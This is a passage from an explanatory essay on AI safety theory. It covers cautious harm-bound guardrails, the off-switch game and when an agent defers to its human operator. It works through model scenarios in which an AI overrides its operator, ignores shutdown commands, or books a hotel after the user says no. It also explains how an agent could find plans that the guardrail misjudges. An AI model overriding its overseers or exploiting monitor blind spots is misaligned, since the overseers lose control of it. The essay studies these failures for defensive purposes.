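So whether a system that is unsure about the river refuses depends on the choice of α. If α is close to 1, the system consults only the most probable theory, as if that theory were certain. If α is close to 0, one far-fetched theory that predicts disaster is enough to block the release.

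The guarantee gives designers a reason to choose a small α. To be 99 per cent sure of the bound at the reservoir, they would need α below about 0.0033. A realistic system would consider far more than three theories, each with a smaller prior. With a million equally probable theories, the same guarantee would need α below 0.00000001. When priors are unequal, designers cannot calculate the limit, because they would have to know which theory is true.

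Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. The two propositions prevent the system from underestimating the risk, but they don't limit how much it can overestimate that risk.

A small α can also help protect the instruments that record harm. Suppose the system learns about floods from a sensor in the town. In one of its theories, "flood" might mean water in the streets, and in another, a report from the sensor. As long as the sensor works, both theories fit the data equally well, so more data cannot favour the correct one. If the sensor breaks, the data start to favour the wrong one, because they come from the sensor. With a small enough α, the plausible set will almost certainly contain both theories until the first failure. If disabling the sensor counts as harm under the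 correct theory, the guardrail can refuse an action that would disable it, even before anyone has seen a sensor being disabled.

### An experiment with an exploding slot machine

The 2024 paper tests its bounds on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. At the start of each episode, the computer gives each arm a random list of ten zeros and ones, which the agent can see, and draws one more list that stays hidden. An arm's average reward is the number of places where its list and the hidden list both have a one. The actual reward varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent gradually learns about the hidden list by pulling arms and seeing the rewards.

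If a single reward is too high, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The researchers set the limit at about the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, so an arm whose average equals the limit would explode on half of its pulls. They wanted to imitate cases where what a user wants to maximise, such as profit, conflicts with safety. The agent favours arms with high expected rewards, which are also the most likely to explode.

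There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, and each one is a theory with the same prior. Before every pull, a guardrail removes the arms whose estimated probability of explosion is above a threshold C. The researchers compared four guardrails:

- The averaging guardrail uses the average over the posterior.
- The weighted-search guardrail uses the theory with the largest product of posterior and risk.
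- The plausible-set guardrail uses the highest risk in the plausible set.
- The "cheating" guardrail knows the hidden list and uses the true risk.

An episode lasted at most 25 pulls and ended early if the guardrail rejected every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and varied C and α.

Even the cheating guardrail allowed many explosions when the threshold C was 0.1, though it almost eliminated them when C was small. An agent that took a risk of 0.1 on all 25 pulls would have a 93 per cent chance of an explosion. The averaging guardrail also prevented explosions when C was small. At larger values it allowed many, and the agent generally earned less than with the cheating guardrail.

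The results for the plausible-set guardrail depended heavily on α. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected an arm, and explosions were frequent. The agent earned more by taking these risks, up to a point, but at C = 0.1 and high α its reward began to fall because so many episodes ended early. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. Raising C made little difference, because the guardrail tended to overestimate the risk. For values of α in between, it performed much like the averaging guardrail, sometimes with fewer explosions and more reward and sometimes the reverse.

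The weighted-search guardrail was about as conservative as the plausible-set guardrail with a low α. The proof for the weighted-search guardrail did not apply here because the agent's choices affect the data and two different hidden lists can predict identical rewards.

Bengio and colleagues also checked how often the plausible-set bound was at least as high as the true risk, this time with an agent that pulled arms at random and with explosions turned off. With a prior of 1/1,024, the theorem guarantees nothing once α is above about 0.001. When α was large, the bound held much more often than the theorem guaranteed, but mainly because of the safer arms. For arms with a true risk of 0.5, a large α usually made the bound too low. The overall success rate can therefore be high even when the bound often fails for the most dangerous actions.

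The experiment was an easy case for the theory because the true list was always among the hypotheses, and there were few enough to consider every one. Even so, using the worst plausible hypothesis had no clear advantage over averaging, except at settings that kept the agent from doing much.

### Does the 2026 guardrail still use the worst theory?

A system that reasons about the real world cannot go through all its theories one by one. A complete theory of everything relevant to a reservoir would be enormous, and the system would have to search for the most alarming plausible one each time it considered an action. The 2024 paper suggests training neural networks to do this search quickly, but warns that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

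The formal guardrail in the 2026 Scientist AI paper does not do this search. To find the rise in log-odds, the Scaffold calculates

Δ = logit Q(H | c, do(release q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(no prediction))

and sets Δ to zero if it is negative. Q is the Predictor's probability, c is the context and q is the answer that the Scaffold might release. The logit is the log-odds. "Do" marks an intervention: the estimate is about what would happen if the Scaffold released the answer, not what someone could infer from seeing it released.

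The paper also uses α for the threshold that Δ must stay below. This threshold limits the risk and does not select theories, so λ stands for it from here on.

The Predictor's estimate averages over theories instead of singling out the worst one, and it also averages over different readings of what counts as harm. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that "flood" means water inside houses and a 30 per cent chance that it includes water in the streets. If the release has a 0.01 chance of causing a flood in the first sense and a 0.40 chance in the second, the posterior estimate is 0.127, and a rule with a limit of 0.2 would allow the release. The 2025 proposal would block it, because that proposal blocks an action if any plausible reading puts the risk above the limit.

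The rule can also be applied to opening the gates, with keeping them closed as the alternative. Suppose every theory gives the town a 0.001 chance of flooding if the gates stay closed. Opening them raises the average probability to 0.034, so the log-odds rise by about 3.55, which multiplies the odds of a flood by about 35. Under the heavy-silt theory alone, the log-odds would rise by about 7.3, which multiplies the odds by about 1,500. If λ is 4, a system following the 2026 rule opens the gates, while one following a rule based on the worst of the three theories would keep them closed.

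The guardrail measures only the risk that an action adds. If λ were 3, the system would refuse this release. But if the storm alone gave the town a 0.02 chance of flooding, raising that to 0.034 would increase the log-odds by only about 0.54. The release would then pass, although the town would be just as likely to flood as in the first case. Bengio and colleagues choose this measure so that the system is responsible only for the harm its output adds compared with withholding it.

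Some predictions change what they predict. If the system announces that a water shortage is likely, residents may fill their tanks and make it more likely. The Scaffold therefore looks for an answer that would still be the Predictor's estimate after its release. Suppose a forecast of 40 per cent would lead to enough hoarding to raise the chance to 60 per cent, while a forecast of 60 per cent would leave it at 60. Only the 60 per cent forecast is consistent. If several answers are consistent, the Scaffold can choose the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm, as long as the rule for choosing is explicit and people can audit it.

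### Where the caution comes from

Besides setting λ low, designers can add a safety margin to allow for errors in the Predictor's estimates. At the reservoir, if those estimates could be off by 0.02, a guardrail with a limit of 0.05 should accept only estimates below 0.03. It would then refuse the action, whose average risk is 0.034, even though no one had singled out the heavy-silt theory. Bengio and colleagues also recommend withholding answers when the system is very uncertain and the stakes are high.

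Such margins matter because the Predictor only approximates the average. It can answer directly or use a component called the Explainer, which proposes statements that might bear on the question, such as "heavy silt has narrowed the channel". The Predictor estimates how likely these statements are to be true, and the system averages its answers over several samples. People can inspect the explanations, but the samples may miss an unlikely but dangerous possibility. If heavy silt has a probability of 0.05 and the system draws 20 independent samples, there is a 36 per cent chance that none includes it, in which case the average would be about 0.004 instead of 0.034.

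The paper also sets a separate limit on the total risk from all the answers a system releases, because small increases could add up to exceed it even if each answer stays under its own threshold. The paper's main safety theorem addresses a different problem, whether training is likely to produce a dangerous Predictor. Neither this theorem nor the 2024 harm bounds can compensate for a hazard missing from the system's theories.

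### What LawZero has built

So far, LawZero has published more theory than working software. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the 2026 paper in July, describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them. For the first stage of the design, software that separates facts from claims in the training data, Bengio and colleagues list requirements but do not provide a finished algorithm. They also leave it to future work to test whether the Predictor is suitably cautious in practice.

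They do not intend to build the Predictor by adapting an existing language model, because its earlier training would not have used data sorted in this way. But they suggest trying this as an experiment to see whether the new training makes a model safer and more accurate.

LawZero's *Research* page presents the 2025 proposal, a non-technical overview and one experimental study. The study tested existing language models, not Scientist AI. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it to identify the sentence. Models from three families could do this, often with perfect accuracy. The researchers discuss whether models might use similar signals to tell that they are in training.

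LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that could be attached to other companies' models, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). In July it had about 40 staff, hoped to reach 100 within a year, and had not decided what its eventual product would be. One executive said LawZero might work with companies such as the Canadian AI developer Cohere, or eventually offer a model of its own.

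LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany to pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada. It described Scientist AI as still under development and said it expected the system to become usable as a guardrail for today's leading models.

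## When does an agent unsure of what people want override them?

In the off-switch game, an agent never does worse by waiting for a person who always decides correctly. But real operators make mistakes, lack information the system has, and use buggy software. *The Veto Variable* (2026) restates the conditions for deference: the agent must be as unsure of its goal as the evidence warrants, it must model the person correctly, and the person's interventions must be good evidence of what they want. When these conditions fail, an agent whose only goal is to serve the person may still act without asking.

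### A person who makes mistakes

Suppose the operator at the dam makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the release is good or bad. As before, the system gives a probability of 0.7 that the release is worth 10 and 0.3 that it is worth −20. If it waits, the operator approves a good release with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 20 = 7 − 13e.

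Opening the gates at once is still worth 1, so waiting is better as long as e is below 6/13, or about 0.46. If the operator errs one time in ten, waiting is worth 5.7. If the operator errs half the time, waiting is worth 0.5, and the system opens the gates without asking.

The system tolerates so much error only because it is so unsure about the release. Let G be the expected benefit from the cases where the plan is good (here 7) and B the expected harm from the cases where it is bad (here 6). If G is larger than B, the agent waits only if

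e < B / (G + B).

If the system assigned only a 1 per cent chance that residents wanted to keep the water, G would be 9.9 and B would be 0.2. It would then stop waiting for any operator who erred more than about 2 per cent of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. There is little doubt that the car should drive there safely. The toddler could hardly understand a problem with the car's driving, let alone respond to it sensibly. They write that it would be irresponsible for the car to show the toddler an off switch.

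Adults make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. To allow for this, the paper considers a "noisily rational" person, who lets a plan worth U go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

If β is close to 0, the person almost never errs, and if β is very large, they choose almost at random. With β = 10, the operator would wrongly stop 27 per cent of the releases worth 10 and wrongly approve 12 per cent of those worth −20, so waiting would be worth about 4.4.

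Theorem 2 gives the incentive to wait when the agent's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(C)

Here π′ is the slope of π, or how quickly the chance of approval rises as the plan gets better. C is a correction, where the person overrules the agent's best guess by stopping a plan that looks good on average or approving one that looks bad.

The proof uses the fact that when U follows a bell curve, E[U·π(U)] = μ·E[π] + σ²·E[π′]. The left side is the value of waiting. If μ is positive, the agent's best alternative is to act at once, which is worth μ. Waiting is therefore better by σ²·E[π′] − μ·(1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the probability that the person stops the plan. If μ is negative, the best alternative is to switch off, which is worth 0. Waiting is then better by σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·E[π], where E[π] is the probability that the person approves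 the plan.

The second term of the theorem is what the agent would expect to lose if corrections came at random, and the first term is what it gains because corrections depend on how good the plan is. For a faulty circuit breaker, the slope is zero, so only the loss remains. If μ is zero, the second term disappears, so the agent gains by waiting for anyone who is even slightly more likely to approve good plans than bad ones.

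The formula is easy to calculate if the person misjudges the plan's value by an amount that also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation s. For a plan with an average value of 10, Δ is:

| Size of the person's errors | σ = 5 | σ = 10 | σ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | 0.04 | 0.83 | 3.96 |
| s = 5 | −0.27 | 0.54 | 3.74 |
| s = 10 | −1.26 | −0.20 | 3.18 |

With s = 10 and σ = 10, for instance, random corrections would lower the agent's expected value by 2.40, and their link to the plan's value would add back only 2.20, so the agent acts at once. An agent with σ = 20 would wait for the same person. If the plan's average value were −10, an agent with a negative Δ would switch itself off instead of acting. An unreliable person therefore gives the agent a reason to go ahead alone only when the plan's average value is positive.

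### Too cautious or too permissive

An operator can err by stopping good releases or by approving bad ones, and the two kinds of mistake affect the agent differently. Wängberg and colleagues allow for any pattern of human error. Besides their three numbers for the agent's belief, they need only two more: the probability that the person decides correctly when the plan is good, r₊, and when it is bad, r₋. For a plan that looks good on average, their result amounts to

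Δ = B·r₋ − G·(1 − r₊)

which at the reservoir is 6r₋ − 7(1 − r₊).

A very cautious operator can give the system a reason to remove the switch, but a permissive one never does. If the operator approves everything, r₋ is 0 and r₊ is 1, so Δ is 0 and the system has no reason to bypass them, though waiting for their approval protects nobody. If the operator stops everything, Δ is −1, and the system opens the gates itself. An operator who catches every bad release can wrongly stop up to six in seven good ones before the system does better by ignoring them.

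Wängberg and colleagues represent a mistaken person as a rational one with the opposite goal. Benavoli and colleagues call this unrealistic, but their objection does not change the calculation, because with only two options a wrong choice has the same effect whatever led to it. Their more substantial objection is that the robot in this model never learns anything about the person's preferences.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds this learning. In the first published version of its game, some of the choices that the person reports to the robot are mistaken. As in the original off-switch game, a robot that is certain of such a person's utility never does best by deferring. For deferring to a fallible person to be its best choice, the robot must therefore be uncertain, and it must also expect to gain more from the person's corrections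 than it loses from their mistakes.

They tested this in 1,000 simulations, each with thirty noisy choices, and compared four ways of estimating utility. One kept only the most probable utility function, which they treat as equivalent to a neural network that gives no measure of uncertainty. A robot using this method never deferred. The other three methods tracked uncertainty with varying accuracy, and each led the robot to defer in some cases. The differences among these three were fairly small, so even a rough measure of uncertainty was much better than none.

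An agent may also see errors where there are none. The operator might think that saving water for crops and making room for the storm can't be compared. If the agent demands a choice anyway, the operator might pick one today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a person will look irrational to the agent, which then has less reason to defer. Developers commonly collect preferences for training language models by asking people to make this kind of forced choice between two answers. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that they can't compare the options, and designing the agent to learn from that reply.

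### A person who cannot see what the agent sees

Even a person who reasons perfectly can make a bad decision if they lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens if the person and the agent each know something the other doesn't.

In their File Deletion Game, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant obtains code that works on only one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values:

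| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code on the newer system just fails to delete the files. Not running the code is worth 0.

Suppose the assistant always waits for approval. A person with version 1.0 expects an average of −1 from running the code and refuses. A person with version 2.0 expects an average of 2 and approves. The expected value of always waiting is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. But both people decide wrongly when the code is legacy code, which works on version 1.0 and fails on version 2.0.

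The assistant can do better by running legacy code immediately and asking only about modern code. Running legacy code is worthwhile on average because it gains 3 half the time and loses 1 the other half. When asked about modern code, the person decides correctly in both cases. The expected value is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the highest possible in this game, so the best assistant sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational person. At a dam, a system that reads hundreds of gauges might likewise bypass an operator, even though only the operator knows what the residents want.

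Garber and colleagues prove that the agent can always defer if the person knows everything the agent knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. But giving the person more information, or the agent less, does not always lead to more deference.

In a variant of the game, the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B:

| Operating system | Type A | Type B |
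|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the best assistant always asks. The person approves if the version is 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an expected value of 1. If the person can see the full version number, they can approve type B on versions 1.1 and 2.0 and refuse it on 1.0. The best assistant now runs type A without asking and asks only about type B, for an expected value of 4/3, compared with 7/6 if it asked every time.

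Letting the two sides communicate would solve the problem, at least in the original File Deletion Game. If the assistant could say whether the code was legacy or modern, the person would approve exactly the two combinations that work. The expected value would rise to 2, and the assistant could always defer. But if the person could instead tell the assistant the version number, the assistant could reach the same value without ever deferring, so full communication would allow either side to make the decision.

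Partial communication has a less predictable effect on how often the agent waits. More possible messages never reduce the value the person and agent can achieve together. But Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the agent one more possible message changes its best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting. In other games, the agent waits less when the person can send fewer messages. More messages or observations let the two coordinate in new ways, and the best of these may require the agent to act without waiting for the person.

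These effects also occur when the person infers nothing from the fact that the agent has asked. In that case, informing the person better can lower the expected value, which could give the agent a reason to keep them less informed. All these results come from small constructed games, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such situations arise in practice.

### A mistake in the agent's own model

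So far the agent has been right about the range of things a person might want. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* considers what happens if programmers make a mistake in specifying that range.

In one scenario, a person recommends moves to an AI system, which then decides for itself. A safe route is worth 1. A risky route is worth 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. One system in ten contains a sign error that makes it value the risky route at 54 when it is worth −50. The faulty system therefore always rates the risky route above the safe one, and takes it whatever the person recommends. In 5 per cent of cases the system is faulty and the risky route is worth −50, which adds an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. Whatever the person recommends, the other outcomes can't offset this loss, because none is worth more than 2.

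If an off switch is added partway along the risky route, the faulty system reaches the switch and ignores it, because it values shutdown at 0 and carrying on at 2 or more. The system may conclude from the person's instruction that the correct value is 54, or that it is 2, but −50 is not among the values it considers.

The same error would make the reservoir system resist the operator instead of deferring. Suppose a sign error makes the system count a release that residents don't want as +20 instead of −20. It then values opening the gates at 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13. It still correctly predicts that the operator will stop the release three times in ten, so it values waiting at 7. It therefore calculates that waiting would lose 6, although waiting would actually gain 6 for the residents.

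Programmers could instead make the system obey any shutdown instruction, whatever it calculates. In Carey's scenario, the person would then recommend the safe route and tell the system to shut down if it reached the switch. A working system would take the safe route, for a value of 1. A faulty one would take the risky route and shut down on the way, for a value of 0, which makes the average 0.9.

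This works only if the faulty system has to go through the switch. If it can bypass the switch, it does, and the loss returns. A large reward for shutting down does not help either, because systems without the error then shut down too.

Another safeguard, which Carey credits to Milli and colleagues, is a trial period in which the agent follows orders and checks how well its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, it keeps following orders for good. But suppose a bug makes the agent record "shut down" and "carry on" as the same action, and it always carries on. It will seem to predict every order perfectly, pass the test, and then ignore shutdown instructions permanently.

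Carey concludes that shutdown should not depend on the whole prior and reward function being free of serious errors. He proposes a small, simple module that checks for shutdown commands and can override the rest of the system. Ideally, people could rigorously verify its code. The rest of the system must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and should have a small incentive to keep it. These properties must hold even if programmers have made large mistakes elsewhere, including in the prior, the reward function or the list of available actions.

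A module like this would make shutdown a rule that designers impose, like a guardrail, rather than just a result of the agent's calculations. Carey thinks such a module is feasible but does not construct one. Verifying the module's code would be easier than verifying that the rest of the system has no reason to bypass it, because that depends on the system's goals, and the module is there in case those goals are wrong.

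### Will the agent want an answer, and believe it?

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025, *Philosophical Studies*) gives two more reasons to doubt that an agent would defer. One is that the agent may not value learning what people want. An agent is guaranteed to value free information only if it maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

Neth argues that designers might have good reasons to build agents that don't maximise expected utility. For example, they might want an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, or one that doesn't assign precise probabilities when it has little evidence. Some of these agents avoid free information because it might mislead them. Real systems can also at best approximate Bayesian updating, because doing it exactly takes too much computation. A capable agent would presumably realise that its updating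 might go wrong, and any chance of this, however small, creates some situations in which it should reject free information.

This objection undermines the analogy with the value of information more than it undermines the off-switch theorem. If the operator never errs, waiting gives the better of U and 0 in every case. An agent that cares more about bad outcomes would still find waiting at least as good as the alternatives, and it does not have to update its beliefs to obey. The objection has more force when the operator can make mistakes.

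Suppose a cautious agent values each option by starting from its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. This is a simple case of the risk-weighted utility that Neth discusses. At the reservoir, opening the gates at once is worth −20 + 0.7² × 30 = −5.3 to this agent, and waiting for a perfect operator is worth 0.7² × 10 = 4.9. But if the operator errs more than about 24 per cent of the time, waiting is worth less than switching itself off, which is worth 0. An agent maximising expected utility would keep waiting up to an error rate of 46 per cent. The cautious agent stops waiting at a much lower error rate, but in this example it switches itself off, so the gates stay closed.

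Neth's other objection is that even an ideal Bayesian agent may not expect the person's answer to reveal what they want. The agent might mishear the answer over a noisy line, or the person might be deceiving themselves or lying, perhaps for strategic reasons.

In Neth's example, a personal assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer always reflects what she wants, asking her first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so booking without asking is better once ε is above about 1.2 per cent.

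The calculation is the same whether the person chooses wrongly or the agent misreads the choice, because the agent gets the same result either way. The threshold is low because Rob is 90 per cent sure that Alice will like the hotel, and would do her little harm if he were wrong.

An agent can want to know what a person says without being willing to let them decide. Rob would still have no objection to hearing Alice's answer, as long as he could decide for himself afterwards. If 5 per cent of answers were misleading and Alice said no, there would still be about a 32 per cent chance that she would like the hotel. On average, booking it would be worth about 11 to her, so Rob would ask, hear no, and book it anyway.

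Neth doubts that it would be practical to program the agent to assume that people always reveal what they want. An agent needs an accurate picture of human psychology for many tasks, such as playing Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. One that ruled out misleading answers would be too limited for people to rely on in important work.

### Might the person want the agent to override them?

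One natural reply to all these cases except the faulty system is that an agent overriding someone who is badly mistaken is doing what that person would want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this for an agent that knows exactly what the person wants, and write that if it expects the person to make a mistake, it should take steps to prevent the mistake. The toddler's parents would agree. At the dam, if the operator really were wrong 60 per cent of the time, waiting would be worth −0.8 and opening the gates would be worth 1, so residents who knew this would prefer the system not to ask.

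The reply holds if the agent is right about how good its plan is likely to be and how often the person errs, and if it measures everything the person cares about. The agent is then choosing the option that is best for the person on average, though it can still be wrong in a particular case.

Suppose the system thinks the operator is no better than a coin toss, but the operator errs only 10 per cent of the time. The system opens the gates, which is worth 1, when waiting would have been worth 5.7. If it makes the opposite mistake and trusts an operator who really is no better than a coin toss, it gets 0.5 instead of 1, a much smaller loss.

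That comparison reverses if the system is justifiably 99 per cent sure that residents want the release. Waiting for a coin toss would then lose the residents 4.85, and bypassing a perfect operator would lose them only 0.2. But if the system is 99 per cent sure when the evidence supports only 70 per cent, it will bypass an operator who errs one time in ten, even if it has judged the operator's reliability correctly. It will calculate that this gains the residents about 0.8, when it actually loses them 4.7. The system could not detect this mistake from its own calculation, so people would need other evidence that its confidence was justified before they could accept the reply.

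Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff in such a game may not capture everything people prefer, so the policy with the highest payoff is not always desirable. Residents might, for instance, value having a human make the final decision about their water. With the operator who is wrong 60 per cent of the time, the system gains 1.8 for them by acting alone. If human control is worth more than 1.8 to them, they would prefer that the system wait, but it will still open the gates if U leaves this out.

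## When does a cautious guardrail permit a harmful action?

A cautious guardrail permits a harmful action when it underestimates the risk. The operator's mistakes do not affect what it blocks, because it does not ask the operator for a decision. The 2024 harm bounds show that permitting a harmful action is unlikely if the true theory is on the system's list, the cut-off α is small enough for that theory's prior, and the data record harm correctly. A working system would also have to approximate the posterior well, including for actions that another AI system has chosen.

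### A theory missing from the list

Suppose nobody has thought of heavy silt, so the reservoir system considers only a clear channel and some silt. The same gauge records now give these two theories posteriors of about 0.84 and 0.16. The highest flood risk under either theory is 0.02, which is below the guardrail's threshold of 0.05, so the gates open. But the channel has heavy silt, and the true risk is 0.60.

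A smaller α would not help, because it can only bring back theories that are on the list. The 2026 rule, which averages over theories, also fails. Leaving the heavy-silt theory off the list lowers the average risk from 0.034 to 0.004. The release then raises the log-odds of a flood by about 1.4 instead of 3.55, so it passes even with the stricter threshold of 3.

Collecting more data can make the system more confident without making it more cautious. A posterior only compares the listed theories with one another. Bengio and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that if the data are independent and the truth is not on the list, the posterior settles on the listed theories with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. These predict the data best but may predict floods badly. Suppose the gauge reads high on half of all wet days, while the some-silt theory predicts 40 per cent and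 the clear-channel theory 10 per cent. After ten wet days with five high readings, the posterior probability of the some-silt theory rises from 0.16 to about 0.96. The system is now nearly sure of a wrong theory, and its harm bound is still 0.02.

The 2026 paper tries to avoid this by making the list of theories as broad as possible. The theories are causal models expressed in natural language, mathematics or computer code of any length. Bengio and colleagues appeal to the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a computer program can carry out any calculation that follows a definite procedure. Every known scientific model could then be written in this form. A correct theory is therefore plausibly on the list, though the paper still has to state this as a requirement. Even so, the system may never consider that theory, because no computer could go through the whole list.

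A guardrail with a narrow world model could easily miss something important. For example, a system that perfectly predicted a river's behavior could still fail to predict that a flood siren would send drivers across a low bridge. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that a guardrail must model people and society as well as physics, because many unforeseen consequences of AI arise through people's actions. He believes that Bengio intends Scientist AI's world model to cover both.

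The 2024 paper also suggests deriving bounds from partial explanations, much as people tell cautious stories about what might go wrong without having a complete theory of the world. Such a bound might not need a single theory that is right about everything, but the paper leaves how to derive one as an open problem.

### A true theory with a small prior

Broadening the list makes it harder to choose α. The 2026 paper suggests a prior that falls exponentially with the length of a theory. If each additional bit halves the prior, a theory 100 bits long (about a dozen characters of text) has a prior of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. To guarantee the 2024 bound with a 10 per cent chance of failure, α would have to be a tenth of that.

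The problem also arises with only three theories. Suppose heavy silt has a prior of 0.05 instead of 1/3, and the other two theories share the rest equally. With δ = 0.1, the guarantee now requires α to be below 0.005. The gauge records and the flood risk under each theory are the same as before, but the results change:

| Prior of heavy silt | Posterior of heavy silt | Harm bound, α = 0.04 | Harm bound, α = 0.004 | Average risk |
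|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.034 |
| 0.05 | 0.0055 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.007 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.004 |

With α = 0.04, the guardrail refuses the release if heavy silt starts at 1/3 and permits it if heavy silt starts at 0.05. The guaranteed chance that the bound holds falls from 88 to 20 per cent. (The last row is the case in which heavy silt is missing from the list.)

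Since designers don't know which theory is true, they can choose a minimum prior and set α to protect against every theory at or above it. A minimum of 0.05 covers at most 20 theories, because the priors can't add up to more than 1. If the true theory's prior is below the minimum, the guarantee weakens as that prior falls and eventually disappears.

Designers who trust their prior could instead average over which theory is true. If theory i is true, the chance that the bound ever fails is at most α/P(i), and never more than 1. Weighting each theory's chance by its prior gives

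P(bound ever fails) ≤ Σ_i min{P(i), α}.

With α = 0.04 and three theories, the chance of failure, averaged over the prior, is at most 12 per cent. The guarantee is much weaker for the unlikely theory, heavy silt. If that theory is true, the chance of failure could be as high as 80 per cent. And if the prior is badly wrong, the 12 per cent bound means little.

A guardrail that averages over theories has no α to choose, but its estimate still depends on the prior. Even with a safety margin of 0.02, it permits the release because the small prior on heavy silt brings the average risk down to 0.007. The 2026 paper also assumes that nobody has manipulated the prior or selected the data to steer the system towards harm.

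### Harm that the records miss

A guardrail also depends on a correct definition of harm. In the example of the town's flood sensor, suppose one theory defines "flood" as water in the streets (the water theory, which is true) and another defines it as a report from the sensor (the report theory). If the water theory starts with a probability of 0.2 and the report theory with 0.8, a century of accurate reports will not change those probabilities.

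The two theories can assign different risks to a new action. Suppose a release has a 0.60 chance of flooding the streets, and 95 per cent of such floods would cut the sensor's power before it sent a report. The risk is 0.60 under the water theory but 0.03 under the report theory. With α = 0.04, both theories are in the plausible set, so the bound is 0.60 and the guardrail refuses.

Suppose mud clogs the sensor, and the dataset records "no flood" on a day when other instruments show water in the streets. The water theory gives such an entry a probability of one in a thousand, while the report theory, which allows for clogged sensors, gives it one half. The entry reduces the posterior of the water theory from 0.2 to about 0.0005. The water theory then drops out of the plausible set, the bound falls to 0.03, and the guardrail permits the release.

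The theorem behind the bound does not apply after the sensor fails, because it assumes that the true theory generates the data. Bengio and colleagues claim protection only up to the first failure. A guardrail could stop an agent from tampering with the sensor, but it could not prevent failures caused by mud or a flat battery. After such a failure, it could permit the actions it was meant to block.

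Scientist AI's software, which enters direct measurements as facts, could introduce a similar error. If it recorded "the street was dry" based only on a broken sensor's reading, the Predictor would have to treat a false statement as certain. Bengio and colleagues expect rare errors of this sort and recommend checking data quality and withholding more answers where errors are possible.

They also assume that the Predictor will not confidently rule out the intended meaning of a statement unless the data settle the question. If that holds, a reading of "harm" under which the action is dangerous still adds to the estimated risk. They suggest testing the assumption with pairs of questions that differ in one respect, such as whether a claim is true and whether somebody made it.

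### An agent that searches for mistakes

Even with the right theories and accurate records, a neural network can only approximate the posterior. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues aim for "epistemic caution", meaning that the Predictor is rarely confident when the exact posterior is not. If the tolerance is 0.1, for example, the Predictor fails when it gives a flood a probability below 0.05 and the posterior is above 0.1. They prove that the share of such failures shrinks to zero with enough computation, if the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on the questions it receives in practice. They acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still give overconfident answers to some rare questions.

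An agent that proposes actions can make those rare questions common. Suppose the guardrail badly underestimates the risk of one plan in 10,000. If an agent drafts 50,000 plans and the guardrail's mistakes are independent, there is a 99 per cent chance that it badly underestimates the risk of at least one. If dangerous plans also tend to have the highest rewards, as in the slot-machine experiment, then after the guardrail removes the dangerous plans it detects, the most rewarding plan left may well be one it missed. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

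The 2024 paper lists as an open problem how to prevent an agent from learning to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator. Bengio returned to this problem in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit. He said that if developers train an agent and a guardrail separately and the agent is much smarter, it could find actions that the guardrail misjudges, much as people find prompts that get around a chatbot's safety training. He proposed that the system estimate how far it can trust each answer and reject questions it cannot answer reliably.

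A cautious guardrail would stop a plan if it detected that its risk estimate was unreliable. But the measure of reliability also comes from a learned model, and an agent that searches widely enough may find a plan for which both estimates are wrong. Even a great deal of computation may not solve this problem. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch et al., 2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that in some cases no efficient external filter can reliably separate harmful prompts or outputs from harmless ones.

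### The 2026 safety theorem

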